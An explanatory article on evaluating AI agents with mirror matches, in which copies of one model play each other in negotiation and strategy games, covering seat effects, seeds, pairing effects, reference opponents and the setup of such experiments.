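# Mirror matches in the evaluation of AI agents: what play between identical models shows, what it leaves out, and how many runs it needs

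## What a mirror match is

An AI agent is a language model set up to act over many steps. At each step, it reads the state of the task and chooses a move or writes a message, continuing until the task ends. Researchers test such agents by having them interact in board games, negotiations and hidden-role games such as Werewolf. In a mirror match, every participant is a copy of the same model. Evaluators compare models by running separate mirror matches with each one and comparing the results.

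Mirror matches are useful because the result of an ordinary match depends on everyone in it. When a strong model beats a weak one, the result may come from the winner's skill, the loser's mistakes, or something about the way these two play together. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) illustrates how hard these are to tell apart. In December 2025, Claude models bought and sold personal belongings on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees in four parallel markets. In two of the markets, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, represented everyone. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Opus agents sold items for an average of $18.63 to other Opus agents and $24.18 to Haiku agents.

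The gap between the two averages may have arisen because Opus pressed harder against a weaker buyer, or because Haiku overpaid whoever was selling. The averages also cover different goods, which may account for part of the gap. For the 161 items that sold at least twice across the four markets, Anthropic estimated that an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, but these figures are averages over whatever partners the agents met. None of the four markets consisted only of Haiku agents, so the results don't show what Haiku buyers pay when no Opus agent is selling.

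Losers' mistakes can distort a ranking. *MINDGAMES* (2026) covers a competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that received 944 agents. In Secret Mafia, a six-player deduction game, a small group of agents broke down unusually often, so an agent could climb the table as much by surviving its opponents' errors as by playing well. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) starts from the general point that a model's score depends on its opponents.

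A model's score does not always depend much on its opponent. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.518 as a seller when the buyer was a copy of itself and 0.513 when the buyer was a different frontier model. But an evaluator who has run only one of the two pairings cannot know whether the other would have given a similar score.

### Players, seats and outcomes

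A small bargaining game illustrates the terms. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a game of this type in Game Arena, a platform where Google DeepMind and Kaggle rank language models. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a pool of items, and each has its own private values for the items. If they agree before the turns run out, each scores the total value of the items it receives; otherwise both score zero. Suppose the pool holds two hats and two books. The first player values a hat at 4 points and a book at 1, and the second values a hat at 1 and a book at 4.

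In a mirror match, copies of the same model play both sides. An evaluator can run mirror matches for model A and for model B, then compare the results. A match with at least two different models is called cross-play. The copies in a mirror match are separate players. Each has its own conversation and its own private values, and neither can read the other's reasoning.

Names for the procedure vary. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) call it "mirror-play" in *PieArena*, a negotiation benchmark built on business-school exercises, and also use the term for two human students bargaining with each other. *SidConArena* (2026), a benchmark built on a trading game, uses "homogeneous self-play" for games in which the same model plays every seat. In the team-based hidden-role games of He and colleagues, one model fills every seat on a team and a different model fills the opposing team, so the match as a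 whole is cross-play even though each agent's teammates are copies of itself.

A seat is a player's position in the match, with its role, resources and place in the order of moves. Seats are seldom equal. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) reports prices for every combination of buyer and seller model in a simulated consumer market. The choice of seller model affected the outcome considerably more than the choice of buyer model. "A sells to B" and "B sells to A" are therefore separate pairings, and an average over both can hide a large difference.

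The scaffold is everything added to a model to make it an agent, such as prompts, memory and tools. A mirror match needs the same model and the same scaffold in every seat, because the scaffold can change results substantially. Zhu and colleagues tested their models first without added modules and then with two, one to track the state of the negotiation and one to plan. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 bargaining over a job offer realised on average 80% of the achievable joint gain without the modules and 90% with them. By this standard, the all-Opus markets of Project Deal were only approximately mirror matches, since each agent had its own owner's instructions.

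A run is one complete match. A cell is the set of all runs that share the same models, seats and conditions. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models bargain with their own copies over a supply contract. They varied whether demand was high or low, which side made the opening offer, and how patient each side was, which gave 16 conditions. Each model played 15 runs in each condition, for a total of 144 cells and 2,160 runs.

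What an evaluator reads off a run can be a joint outcome or a relative one. A joint outcome belongs to the whole match, as total surplus does, or the survival of a shared resource. A relative outcome is what one player gains at another's expense. Four possible endings of the hats-and-books game show that the two can move independently:

| Ending | First player | Second player | Total | First player's share |
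|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hats to the first player, both books to the second | 8 | 8 | 16 | 50% |
| Both hats and a book to the first player, a book to the second | 9 | 4 | 13 | 69% |
| One hat and one book each | 5 | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

In the general form given by Zhu and colleagues, a player's surplus is *s* = *u* − *b*, where *u* is what the deal is worth to the player and *b* is what the player would get if the talks failed. The total pie is the sum of the two surpluses, *P* = *s*₁ + *s*₂, and each player's pie share is *s*/*P*. Efficiency is *P* divided by the largest total that the scenario allows. In the hats-and-books game, *b* is zero for both players and the largest total is 16, so the 9–4 deal has an efficiency of 13/16, or 81%. The even split of one hat and one book each looks fairer, but its efficiency is 63%.

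In a mirror match, one model produces the whole total. The player with 9 points and the player with 4 are both model A, so their shares, averaged over many runs, reflect how A plays the two seats and what the seats are worth. Comparison with a mirror match also helps explain a lopsided result between different models. In Liang and Xu's figures, the buyer got 37.9% of the surplus when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played both seats, and 35.2% when GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini. Most of the gap from an even split was therefore present between identical players, and only 2.7 percentage points of it came from pairing a strong seller with a weaker buyer.

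### Three kinds of seed

Computers make random draws from a starting number called the seed, and the same seed gives the same draws. Three separate sources of chance affect a match between language models, and writers use "seed" for all of them.

The setup seed fixes the starting position: the map, the cards, or, in the bargaining game, the contents of the pool and the players' private values. Unless otherwise specified, "seed" means the setup seed.

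The sampling seed determines the random draws that produce a model's text. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software draws one of them. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the most likely token. Two runs from the same starting position can therefore diverge if an early sentence comes out differently and the other player answers it differently. *Age of LLM* (2026), a benchmark built on a two-player strategy game, used a temperature of 0.7 with no fixed sampling seed and ran each of its 54 matches once. The paper acknowledges that it therefore has no estimate of how much a model's results vary from run to run and cannot distinguish robust play from a lucky sample.

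The training seed is used earlier, when the model is trained. Training typically starts from random weights (the numbers that make up the model) and goes through the data in a random order, and the seed determines both. A developer who repeats the training with a different seed gets a different model, though perhaps one similar in most respects. A match between the two models would be cross-play, since their weights differ.

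The copies in a mirror match have the same weights and the same starting situation. They can still behave differently within a single match because they sample their text separately and occupy different seats.

These seeds can't replace one another. A hundred runs from one starting position give a good estimate of how much results vary because of randomness in the generated text, but not of how they vary across starting positions. Running each of a hundred starting positions once covers the setups well but leaves the two sources of variation mixed together. Neither design shows what a second training run would have produced.

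### Self-play, and the other meaning of "mirrored"

Many papers refer to mirror matches as self-play, but that term has an older use, for a training method that updates a model's weights using games it plays against copies of itself. AlphaGo, the program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, improved this way. Self-play as evaluation records how a model's copies interact without changing the model.

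Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) did both in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*. Their game was Deal or No Deal, in which two players divide books, hats and balls, much as in the example above. First they had unmodified models play their own copies. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.4 points and GPT-4 averaged 4.3, where the highest possible average was 7.5. Then they trained GPT-3.5 for up to ten rounds. In each round, two copies played 500 games, and the researchers finetuned the model on the dialogues that had earned an above-average reward. The model's score against its own copy rose as high as 5.8. Only the scoring is a mirror match in the evaluator's sense. Each round of finetuning produces new weights, so the 0.4 and the 5.8 are mirror results for two different models, and one can compare them as one would compare GPT-3.5 with GPT-4.

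In the same study, the researchers could change the reward so that one player's gain was exactly the other's loss. The average score in self-play is then always zero, however well or badly the model plays, so they had to use GPT-4 as an outside opponent to judge progress.

Agents trained by self-play can be evaluated against opponents other than themselves. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) trains agents on 51,200 self-play samples per task, then tests them against outside opponents, including Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, with each side moving first equally often. An opponent that stays the same for every tested model is called a reference opponent.

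One practice falls between the two senses. In work by He and colleagues, models reflected on self-play games and wrote strategy playbooks for later use. The weights don't change, but adding a playbook to the prompt changes the scaffold, so an evaluator should treat the resulting agent as a new contestant.

"Mirrored" is also ambiguous, and the confusion can be worse. When Plomecka and colleagues mirror a match, they schedule it twice with the same setup seed and swap the seats. In the bargaining game, model A would first have the values that favour hats while B had those that favour books; then they would swap seats and bargain over the same pool. This helps separate a model's skill from the advantage of its seat. Both matches are cross-play. Plomecka and colleagues exclude matches between copies of one model from their ranking, so a reader who took their mirrored matches for mirror matches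 would think the ranking was based on the matches it leaves out. "Seat-swapped replay" is a safer name.

### What the evaluator has to decide

Comparing models in this way requires deciding what to measure (a joint outcome, a relative one, or both) and whether to pair each model only with itself, also with the other models, or with a reference opponent. Researchers must also decide what to hold fixed, such as the scaffold, the seats and the setup seeds, and how many runs to make. The number of runs varies widely. Zhu and colleagues made 20 runs per model in mirror matches and 6 for each assignment of two different models to the roles, while the budget for *Age of LLM* covered 54 matches in total.

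## What comparing mirror matches isolates

Suppose a team runs mirror matches with model A, then with model B, and A's copies reach better deals. This result compares a group made up entirely of A with a group made up entirely of B. It doesn't show whether a single A would improve a group of Bs, and adding one could make the group do worse. Writing the outcome of a match as a sum of parts shows why.

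### The outcome as a sum of parts

Take a match with two seats. Let y_ij be the average outcome, over many runs, when model i plays seat 1 and model j plays seat 2. The outcome can be any number that the evaluator reads off a run, such as total surplus or the score of seat 1. Then

y_ij = m + a_i + b_j + g_ij

Here m is the average over all pairings of the models under study, a_i is what model i adds on average when it plays seat 1, and b_j is what model j adds on average when it plays seat 2. Both a_i and b_j can be negative. The pairing effect, g_ij, is what remains after subtracting m, a_i and b_j. By convention, the a terms and the b terms each sum to zero over the models, and the pairing effects for each model in each seat sum to zero over its partners.

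This equation holds however the agents behave, because any table of averages can be split this way. The size of the pairing effects must be measured. If they are all zero, each model's average result in each seat is enough to predict the average result of every pairing.

For the two mirror matches, the equation gives

y_AA = m + a_A + b_A + g_AA

y_BB = m + a_B + b_B + g_BB

Subtracting one from the other removes m:

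y_AA − y_BB = (a_A − a_B) + (b_A − b_B) + (g_AA − g_BB)

The mirror difference combines A's advantage over B in seat 1, its advantage in seat 2, and the difference in how well each model suits its own copy. Even without pairing effects, the model's contribution counts twice, once per seat. In a six-player game it counts six times, and there is also an effect for every combination of players.

Now replace only one player. Start with two Bs and give seat 1 to A:

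y_AB − y_BB = (a_A − a_B) + (g_AB − g_BB)

The b terms drop out because seat 2 has not changed, and the pairing effects are now those of A with B and of B with B. Neither mirror match contains g_AB, so running more mirror matches cannot supply it.

A model's results are likely to depend on whether it plays with its own copy or with a different model. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) describes games between two copies of one model. Where the players do best by choosing the same action, identical reasoning helps because both copies tend to settle on the same obvious choice. Where they do best by choosing different actions, identical reasoning hurts because neither copy has a reason to be the one that deviates. A partner that reasons differently might do worse in the first type of game and better in the second, so the same model could have a positive g_AA in one game and a negative one in another.

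### An invented example

The numbers in this table are invented. They give the joint surplus, out of a possible 100, for each way of seating two models.

| | A in seat 2 | B in seat 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A in seat 1 | 90 | 60 |
| B in seat 1 | 62 | 70 |

In mirror matches, the surplus is 20 points higher with two As than with two Bs, but replacing only one B with A lowers it. The surplus falls from 70 to 60 if A takes seat 1 and to 62 if A takes seat 2. Replacing the other B as well raises it to 90, a gain of 30 or 28 points.

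Such a table could result if A opens by listing its private values and expects the same in return, while B reveals little. Two As then find the best trade immediately, and two Bs haggle their way to a decent deal. When A meets B, B uses A's list to bargain but reveals nothing useful in return, and they settle on a poor trade or none. An evaluator who saw only the mirror matches would recommend A even to a user whose agent will mostly meet Bs.

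The general relation is that the mirror difference equals the two single replacements plus a correction:

y_AA − y_BB = (y_AB − y_BB) + (y_BA − y_BB) + (y_AA + y_BB − y_AB − y_BA)

In the example, this is −10 − 8 + 38 = 20. The last bracket contains only pairing effects, since the other terms cancel. When it is zero, the mirror difference is the sum of the two single replacements. Here it is 38, which is larger than the mirror difference of 20.

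The average m is 70.5. Model A contributes +4.5 in seat 1 and +5.5 in seat 2, and model B contributes −4.5 and −5.5. The pairing effect is +9.5 for each mirror match and −9.5 for each mixed one. The mirror difference is 9 + 11 = 20, because the pairing effects cancel. This happens in any table of only two models, since the convention that pairing effects sum to zero forces g_AA and g_BB to be equal. The cancellation doesn't make the mirror difference a more reliable guide to the effect of replacing one player. In seat 1, A does 28 points better than B beside an A and 10 points worse beside a B, and the 9 points are the average of these two differences.

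With more than two models in the comparison, the pairing effects need not cancel. For example, if every pairing of models A, B and C yields 60 points except A with A, which yields 72, the mirror difference between A and B is 12 points. Of these, 4 come from seat 1, 4 from seat 2 and 4 from the pairing effects. In this example, A does better than B only when its partner is another A, so replacing one B with an A in a group of Bs does not change the yield.

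### How large pairing effects are in practice

Some agents show almost no pairing effects. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tests language models on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and help one another with limited hints. In teams of identical players, Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points and o4-mini 11.3. The researchers then formed teams of two to five players, with one Grok 3 Mini and the rest o4-mini. These mixed teams scored between the two mirror results, as one would expect if there were no pairing effects and every seat mattered equally. Under those conditions, the one stronger player should add half of the 3.6-point gap in a team of two and a fifth of it in a team of five. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and it covers only one pair of models.

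The same paper contrasts this with older Hanabi agents, trained by reinforcement learning, which play much worse with unfamiliar partners than with themselves. During training, they can develop private conventions, such as using a colour hint to mean "discard your oldest card". A partner from another training run has not learned the convention. In the outcome equation, these agents have a large positive g_AA.

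Self-play does not always produce private conventions. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports a test of five versions of a simulated driver, trained by self-play from different training seeds. The researchers paired each version with its own copies and with the other versions. Success rates and realism in the mixed pairings stayed within the variation seen among the mirror pairings. However, the same method produced all five versions, so they had more in common than models from two companies usually do. The result is good evidence that the training seed mattered little here, but weaker evidence about unrelated models in general.

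### Why a competitive game gives one half

A game is constant-sum if the players' scores always add up to the same number. Chess is an example, with 1 point for a win, half a point for a draw and none for a loss. In a two-player constant-sum game, the average score in a mirror match provably contains no information about strength.

Let two copies of a model, X and Y, play for a total of 1 point, with a fair coin deciding who gets seat 1. Let v be the expected score of seat 1 when the model plays both seats. The expected score of seat 2 is then 1 − v. Copy X gets seat 1 half the time and seat 2 half the time, so its expected score is

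½ × v + ½ × (1 − v) = ½

The v terms cancel, so the result is the same for a grandmaster, a beginner and a program that moves at random. If the scores sum to some other constant, each copy's expected score is half of that constant, which is zero in a zero-sum game. The same holds when two copies divide a surplus, because their shares of any deal add up to 100%. A model that plays both seats equally often therefore averages a 50% share in its own mirror matches, however hard it bargains.

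Recording seat 1's score separately avoids the cancellation, but it doesn't measure strength. A better model tends to raise seat 1's score when it plays seat 1 and lower it when it plays seat 2, and a mirror match shows only the combined effect. An example from He and colleagues uses Werewolf, a game in which a few secret werewolves play against a majority of villagers. With GPT-5-mini in every seat, the werewolves won 37% of games. With the much smaller Gemma3-12B in every seat, they won 90%. Gemma3-12B's werewolves faced Gemma3-12B villagers, so the higher win rate doesn't show that it is the better werewolf. Against the other models in the tournament, GPT-5-mini's werewolves won 89% of games.

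A mirror match of a competitive game can still show other things, such as whether one side has an advantage. In Chameleon, another hidden-role game in the same study, the minority side won between 92% and 100% of mirror games for all seven models. This consistency suggests that the advantage comes from the game itself or from a weakness that all seven models share. The werewolves' win rates ranged from 37% to 90%, so in that game a side's advantage depends heavily on which model is playing.

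In noughts and crosses, the seat advantage and the number of draws can change with skill while the average score stays at one half. Two perfect players always draw. When two players choose moves at random, the first player wins about 58% of games and about 13% are draws. The draw rate distinguishes perfect players from random ones here, but in an unfamiliar game a high draw rate could equally mean that both copies play well or that neither knows how to win.

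The length of the match can also vary. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) uses both seat advantage and length to screen games before any language model plays them. Its program generates two-player, zero-sum card games with betting, and each new game goes through 2,000 trial deals in which both seats choose moves at random. A game is rejected if either seat wins more than 65% of the deals that have a winner, or if play takes more than ten moves per player on average. These limits, along with some checks on the rules, left 2,000 games out of 12,351. The trial deals are a simple mirror match, with the same random player in both seats, and the evaluators use them to learn about the game.

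Finally, a mirror match can show how often the model bluffs, breaks a promise, threatens its opponent or tries an illegal move. The two copies' rates of these behaviors don't have to sum to a constant. Both could lie in every round, and their scores would still average one half.

### Using the same opponent for everyone

To measure strength in a competitive game, evaluators need an opponent other than the model itself. One option is a reference opponent, R. With R in seat 2, the comparison becomes

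y_AR − y_BR = (a_A − a_B) + (g_AR − g_BR)

Only one player has changed, so the contribution of seat 2 cancels out. Repeating the matches with R in seat 1 and averaging keeps the result from depending on one seat. The remaining pairing effects are those of A against R and B against R.

Shadarevian and colleagues used this design to find out whether more reasoning helps. They ran four models at a low and a high effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it acts. Both versions of each model played identical deals against the same two opponents, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was near the top of the study's ranking, and Gemma 4 31B, which was in the middle. The researchers measured the margin, which is the chips a player gains minus the chips its opponent gains, and subtracted the low-effort margin from the high-effort one for each of 260 matched pairs. Mirror matches could not have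 shown the effect on margins, because the margin averages zero when a model plays itself at the same effort setting.

The table gives the gains with 95% confidence intervals. If the study were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value.

| Model | Gain from high effort (chips per game) | 95% confidence interval | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
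| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.53 | +0.40 to +0.60 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.37 | −0.31 to +1.21 | 104 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.19 | 0.00 to +0.36 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.06 | −1.83 to +2.00 | 32 |

All four estimates are positive, but only the interval for Gemini 3.1 Pro excludes zero, and that estimate comes from just three games. The researchers calculated the intervals by resampling whole games, and with only three to resample, the true uncertainty may well be much larger.

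The design is sound, but the evidence from it is still thin.

The choice of reference opponent can determine which model scores higher. In the invented example, with B as the reference opponent in seat 2, model A scores 60 and B scores 70. With A as the reference opponent, A scores 90 and B scores 62. In both cases the reference model scores higher because only it plays its own copy. Using a third model as the reference avoids this bias, though it may still suit one contestant better than the other.

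A similar pattern appears in the head-to-head margins reported by Shadarevian and colleagues. Claude Fable 5.1 beat GPT-5.4 by an average of 0.44 chips per game, while GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.4 by only 0.02. If GPT-5.4 were the only reference opponent, Fable would look stronger than Astra, but Astra beat Fable by 0.84 when the two met. However, Fable and GPT-5.4 played only 80 paired deals, and the margin between them is not statistically distinguishable from zero, so the reversal could be due to chance.

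One of the card games shows how a real reversal could happen. It has three cards, and both players know who holds the queen. An opponent who bets must hold either the king, which beats the queen, or the jack, which wins only if the queen's holder folds. Astra sometimes bluffed with the jack, as game theory recommends. Llama 3.3 70B called every time it held the queen, and Astra lost six chips on each bluff. GPT-5.4 folds the queen, so the same bluff would have worked against it. Astra ranked first over all 50 games but had a strength of −0.95 chips per game in this one. That figure is within sampling noise, but the moves show that whether a bluff is a mistake depends on the opponent.

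A perfect opponent has a different drawback in that it doesn't reveal differences among strong players. For 27 of the games, the researchers could calculate an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by deviating alone. The best anyone can do against an equilibrium player is break even on average over both seats of a zero-sum game. The five frontier models did so, averaging −0.004 chips per deal. The three weakest models lost 0.88, so an equilibrium opponent does separate weak players from strong ones.

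### When the order changes

*Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 12 video games, two of which also let the models fight one another. The models ranked differently in the two kinds of play.

In the fighting game Street Fighter III, the single-player test had ten stages against the game's scripted bots, with 10 points for each stage cleared. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 33.3, GPT-4o 29.7 and Minitron-8B, a small open model, 23.3. An agent that pressed buttons at random scored 10. In the head-to-head tournament, eight models fought in pairs, always with the same character, and Minitron-8B finished first.

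The change was more striking in the strategy game StarCraft II. Minitron-8B never beat the built-in bots, while GPT-4o won every match against them. In the seven-model tournament, the two finished in the same group, behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Park and colleagues suggest that an adversary changes the dynamics of the game. That is plausible, since a bot follows its script and a language model may leave openings that a simple, aggressive player can exploit. But some of the reordering may be luck, because each pair of models fought only three rounds of Street Fighter and one round of StarCraft, and the bot scores varied widely between runs (o3-mini's had a standard deviation of 15.3).

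The StarCraft bots were also too strong for many of the contestants. All eight open models scored zero against them, so the test could not rank those models. A model that almost won and one that never built an army could both score zero. The tested models must sometimes beat and sometimes lose to a good reference opponent.

Rankings carry over in other settings. Shadarevian and colleagues had three language models write complete strategies for 20 of their card games and used these scripts as opponents. Models that ranked higher in the tournament also did better against the scripts. Each extra chip per game in the ranking was associated with 0.92 extra chips against a script the player did not know (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.58), and 1.10 against one it knew.

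The choice of reference opponent probably matters more when players can interfere with each other. *PillagerBench* (2025) sets teams of agents against each other in Minecraft. Its agent, TactiCrafter, played 20 consecutive episodes against an identical copy, adapting as it went, before facing the built-in opponents. In a scenario where the opponent's strategy mattered a lot, TactiCrafter had become too specialised against itself and did worse. In another, where the opponent had little influence on a team's own objectives, the practice could improve its results. Evaluators can use almost any reference opponent if players mostly work side by side, but they need several if players can block or deceive each other.

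### When the difference is capability

Neither mirror matches nor reference opponents explain why two models get different results. Model A may be better than B at planning, but it may also be more polite, quicker to compromise, more inclined to share information or more familiar with the game from its training data. The a, b and g terms combine the effects of all these differences. A company's newer model usually differs from its older one in many ways at once, so finding that the more capable model reached better deals doesn't show that its capability was the reason.

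Technical differences add to the problem. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* compares models run on the researchers' own machines with models run on a provider's servers. The two groups differed in software and number of trials, and the paper acknowledges that it can't cleanly separate capability from these factors. Larger models did not consistently coordinate better, which suggests that training data or instruction tuning mattered more than size.

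To attribute a difference to one property, an evaluator has to change only that property. The effort comparison changes the reasoning setting and keeps the weights, deals and opponents the same. He and colleagues vary the prompt, matching a model that has extra instructions against the same model without them. Even the best-controlled of these experiments, including the mirror matches in later sections, shows only the effect of the property it changes. More reasoning, for example, may improve play in a card game without making the model better at negotiation.

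Giving one player more reasoning and keeping its opponent fixed shows what that player gains, while giving it to both copies in a mirror match shows what happens to the pair. The second result is the relevant one if everyone will use the new setting. The two results could easily differ in a negotiation, where extra reasoning might win one side a larger share without increasing the total.

| Question | Pairing to run | Result to compare |
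|---|---|---|
| What happens if every player switches from B to A? | A with A; B with B | Joint outcome |
| What happens if one player switches to A and the other stays B? | A with B in both seat orders; B with B | Joint outcome, or the score of the seat that changed |
| Does A work unusually well with its own copies, compared with B? | All four pairings of A and B | AA + BB − AB − BA |
| Which model wins when A meets B? | A against B, in both seat orders | Score or share |
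| Which model does better against a particular opponent? | A against R; B against R, in both seats | Score or share |
| Does more reasoning help one player? | The same model at each setting, against R | Score or share |
| Does more reasoning help the whole group? | Mirror matches at each setting | Joint outcome |
| Does one seat have an advantage when the same model plays both? | Mirror matches, with several models | Score by seat |
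| How often do copies draw, stall, lie or break the rules? | Mirror matches | Counts and match length |

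## Setting up the matches: seats, copies and what the players are told

Before the first run, the evaluator has to decide how to keep everything except the model the same, including the software, seats, error handling and prompt wording.

### Making the copies identical

A provider can change the model behind a general name without notice, so an evaluator should request a dated version and record it, along with the temperature and the reasoning setting. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, say that exact copies must share the same base model, quantization, orchestration software and prompt instructions. Quantization means storing a model's weights at lower precision to make it cheaper to run. It is easy to overlook, because two servers may offer the same model at different precisions, and a match with one copy on each would not quite be a mirror match.

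Some settings can't be equal across models. The two-player games in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* used a temperature of 0.7 for every model except GPT-5.6 Luna, which ran at its fixed default. This doesn't undermine Luna's mirror matches, since both copies had the same setting, but it adds another difference between Luna and the models it is compared with.

Two bargaining copies that write to the same notes file can read each other's private values, even if their conversations are separate. The evaluator can check for such leaks by putting an unusual code word in one copy's private instructions and searching for it in everything the other copy receives. Memory can also leak between runs. If a scaffold saves lessons from one match for the next, the tenth run depends on the first nine, so the evaluator should clear the saved lessons after every run unless the study is about learning.

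### Seats, labels and the first move

A mirror match doesn't need the seat swap that cross-play needs, because exchanging two identical copies changes nothing. But the evaluator still has to separate features of a seat that would otherwise always occur together. For example, if the buyer always makes the opening offer, the buyer's share reflects the effects of both being the buyer and going first. Letting the seller open in half the runs separates these effects.

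With few runs, having the buyer open in exactly half of them is better than tossing a coin for each one. Twenty fair tosses give a 10–10 split only about 18% of the time. The order of the runs should still be random, so that a change on the provider's side doesn't affect only the runs in which the buyer opens.

The order of options in the prompt can also make two copies seem to coordinate, if the model tends to choose whatever comes first in a list. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* guards against this by rotating the action labels from trial to trial and reporting how much the score varies across rotations. The strictest test shows the two copies in a run different orders, because copies that see the same rotated list can still match by both picking the top item.

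### Token budgets and failed moves

The evaluator should fix how many tokens a copy may use per turn and per match, and give every model the same limits. Equal limits don't guarantee equal amounts of reasoning, because models divide text into tokens differently and some write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. A limit that model A never reaches may cut model B off in mid-sentence, and the comparison then partly measures the effect of the limit. A few pilot runs will show how often each model reaches the limit.

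The rules also need to cover a copy that runs out of tokens, because it often produces no valid move. *RuleSmith* (2026), a system that uses language-model players to balance a strategy game, substitutes a legal action when a player's choice is missing, unreadable or illegal. The substitute is an attack if one is possible, otherwise gathering resources, otherwise moving, and otherwise passing. This lets the game continue, but the software then chooses some of the moves and favours aggressive ones, so a model that wrote only nonsense would attack at every opportunity.

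The rule for scoring incomplete runs can reverse a comparison. Suppose model A's copies complete 80 of 100 negotiations, with an average surplus of 80 points, and in the other 20 a copy refuses to continue. Model B's copies complete all 100 and average 70. If the evaluator discards the incomplete runs, A leads by 80 to 70. If the evaluator counts them as no agreement, with zero surplus, A's average falls to 64 and B leads.

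Failures the model causes should normally count against it, since a user would encounter them too. A provider's outage should not count, and the evaluator can repeat that run from the same setup seed. Allowing retries after an illegal move is reasonable if every model gets the same number. The evaluator should also report failures separately for each model, because in a constant-sum game the average score remains one half however often the model fails.

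### Using identical players to test the game

Because mirror matches reveal whether one side has an advantage, *RuleSmith* uses them to search for fair rules.

Its game, CivMini, sets two factions against each other on a seven-by-seven grid. The Empire has farmers, who collect resources, and soldiers, who fight. Both move one cell per turn. The Nomads have only cavalry, which move two cells per turn and earn resources by killing. A faction wins by destroying the other's city or, if both cities stand after 16 turns, by having the higher score.

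Twelve numbers in the rules are adjustable, including the cavalry's hit points and the cost of a new unit, which makes about 19 billion possible versions of the game. In the main experiments, two copies of InternVL3.5-8B, a small open model, play 16 to 64 games of each version under test. The system then calculates how unbalanced the version is:

L = |w_E − 0.5| + |w_N − 0.5| + 0.5 w_D

Here w_E and w_N are the shares of games won by the Empire and the Nomads, and w_D is the share of draws. L is zero when each faction wins half the games. Bayesian optimisation, a search method, uses the results so far to choose the next version to test, and promising versions get more games. One search tries 100 versions over about 3,500 games.

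The game was unbalanced at first. The Empire won every game under the researchers' initial rules and only 11.3% of games under the default rules in their released code. The table shows results from new games played after each search had finished.

| Rules | Games | Empire wins | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default rules, before any search | 300 | 11.3% | 8.2% to 15.4% |
| Original optimised rules | 500 | 47.6% | 43.3% to 52.0% |
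| Repeat search 1 | 300 | 51.7% | 46.0% to 57.3% |
| Repeat search 2 | 300 | 49.3% | 43.7% to 55.0% |
| Repeat search 3 | 300 | 52.7% | 47.0% to 58.2% |
| Search with a different method of choosing versions | 300 | 57.7% | 52.0% to 63.1% |

The last search had found a version with L = 0, but the Empire won 57.7% of the new games. Picking the best-looking of 100 versions from a few dozen games each tends to favour lucky results, so the new games are essential. Even the good results don't prove that the game is balanced because, as the researchers point out, failing to detect an imbalance is different from showing that it is smaller than five percentage points.

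They also paired the 8B model with a smaller version, InternVL3.5-2B. Under the rules that gave two 8B copies a 51–49 split, the Empire won 24% of games when the small model played it against the large one, and 81% when the models swapped sides. Another search, in which the small model always played the Empire and the large one the Nomads, produced rules that gave the two models a 47–53 split. But in mirror matches under these rules, the Empire won 81% of games between small copies and 75% between large ones, because the search had made up for the weaker player by strengthening its faction.

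Rules tuned to balance matches between copies of one model also worked for copies of the other. Rules tuned with InternVL3.5-8B gave a 50–50 split between copies of Qwen3.5-9B, and rules tuned with Qwen gave a 49–51 split between copies of InternVL. In 60 games between human players, the Empire won 53.3%, though only a few people took part. However, all the language models had a strategy guide for their faction in the prompt, so a bad guide could make a faction look weak with every model.

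### When copies make the same choice

Even in a fair game, identical players may do unusually well or badly because they think alike. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) gives the example of two robots that start midway between two charging bays. Each bay has room for one robot, so both can recharge at once only if they choose different bays, but neither knows which bay the other will choose.

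Suppose that each copy goes left with probability p, and that the two draws are independent. The copies choose different bays with probability

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

and the same bay with probability 1 − 2p(1 − p).

| Chance that each copy goes left | Different bays | Same bay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 42% | 58% |
| 90% | 18% | 82% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

Copies that choose between the two bays with equal probability collide half the time. No other probability does better, and copies that always choose the same bay collide every time. If the task instead rewarded meeting at the same bay, copies that always made the same choice would always succeed, while those that randomised evenly would succeed half the time. Two different models could avoid every collision in the original task if one always went left and the other always went right, but copies can't do this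 unless something distinguishes them.

The overall frequency of each choice can hide the problem. Suppose a model goes to the bay nearer the top of the map 90% of the time, and the evaluator turns the map at random before each run. Over many runs, each copy goes left about half the time, as if it chose at random. The copies still collide in 82% of runs, because in each run both favour the same bay.

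Separate sampling seeds don't remove this correlation. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, each copy states how likely it is to take each action, and the researchers calculate the expected joint payoff. They score it from −1 for the worst outcome to +1 for the best, with 0 for the game's lowest-paying symmetric equilibrium. In the charging-bay game, a score of 0 means the robots choose different bays half the time, and −0.5 means a quarter of the time. Three Gemma models had positive scores in games that reward matching but scored below −0.5 in games that reward different choices, where they would have done better by randomising evenly.

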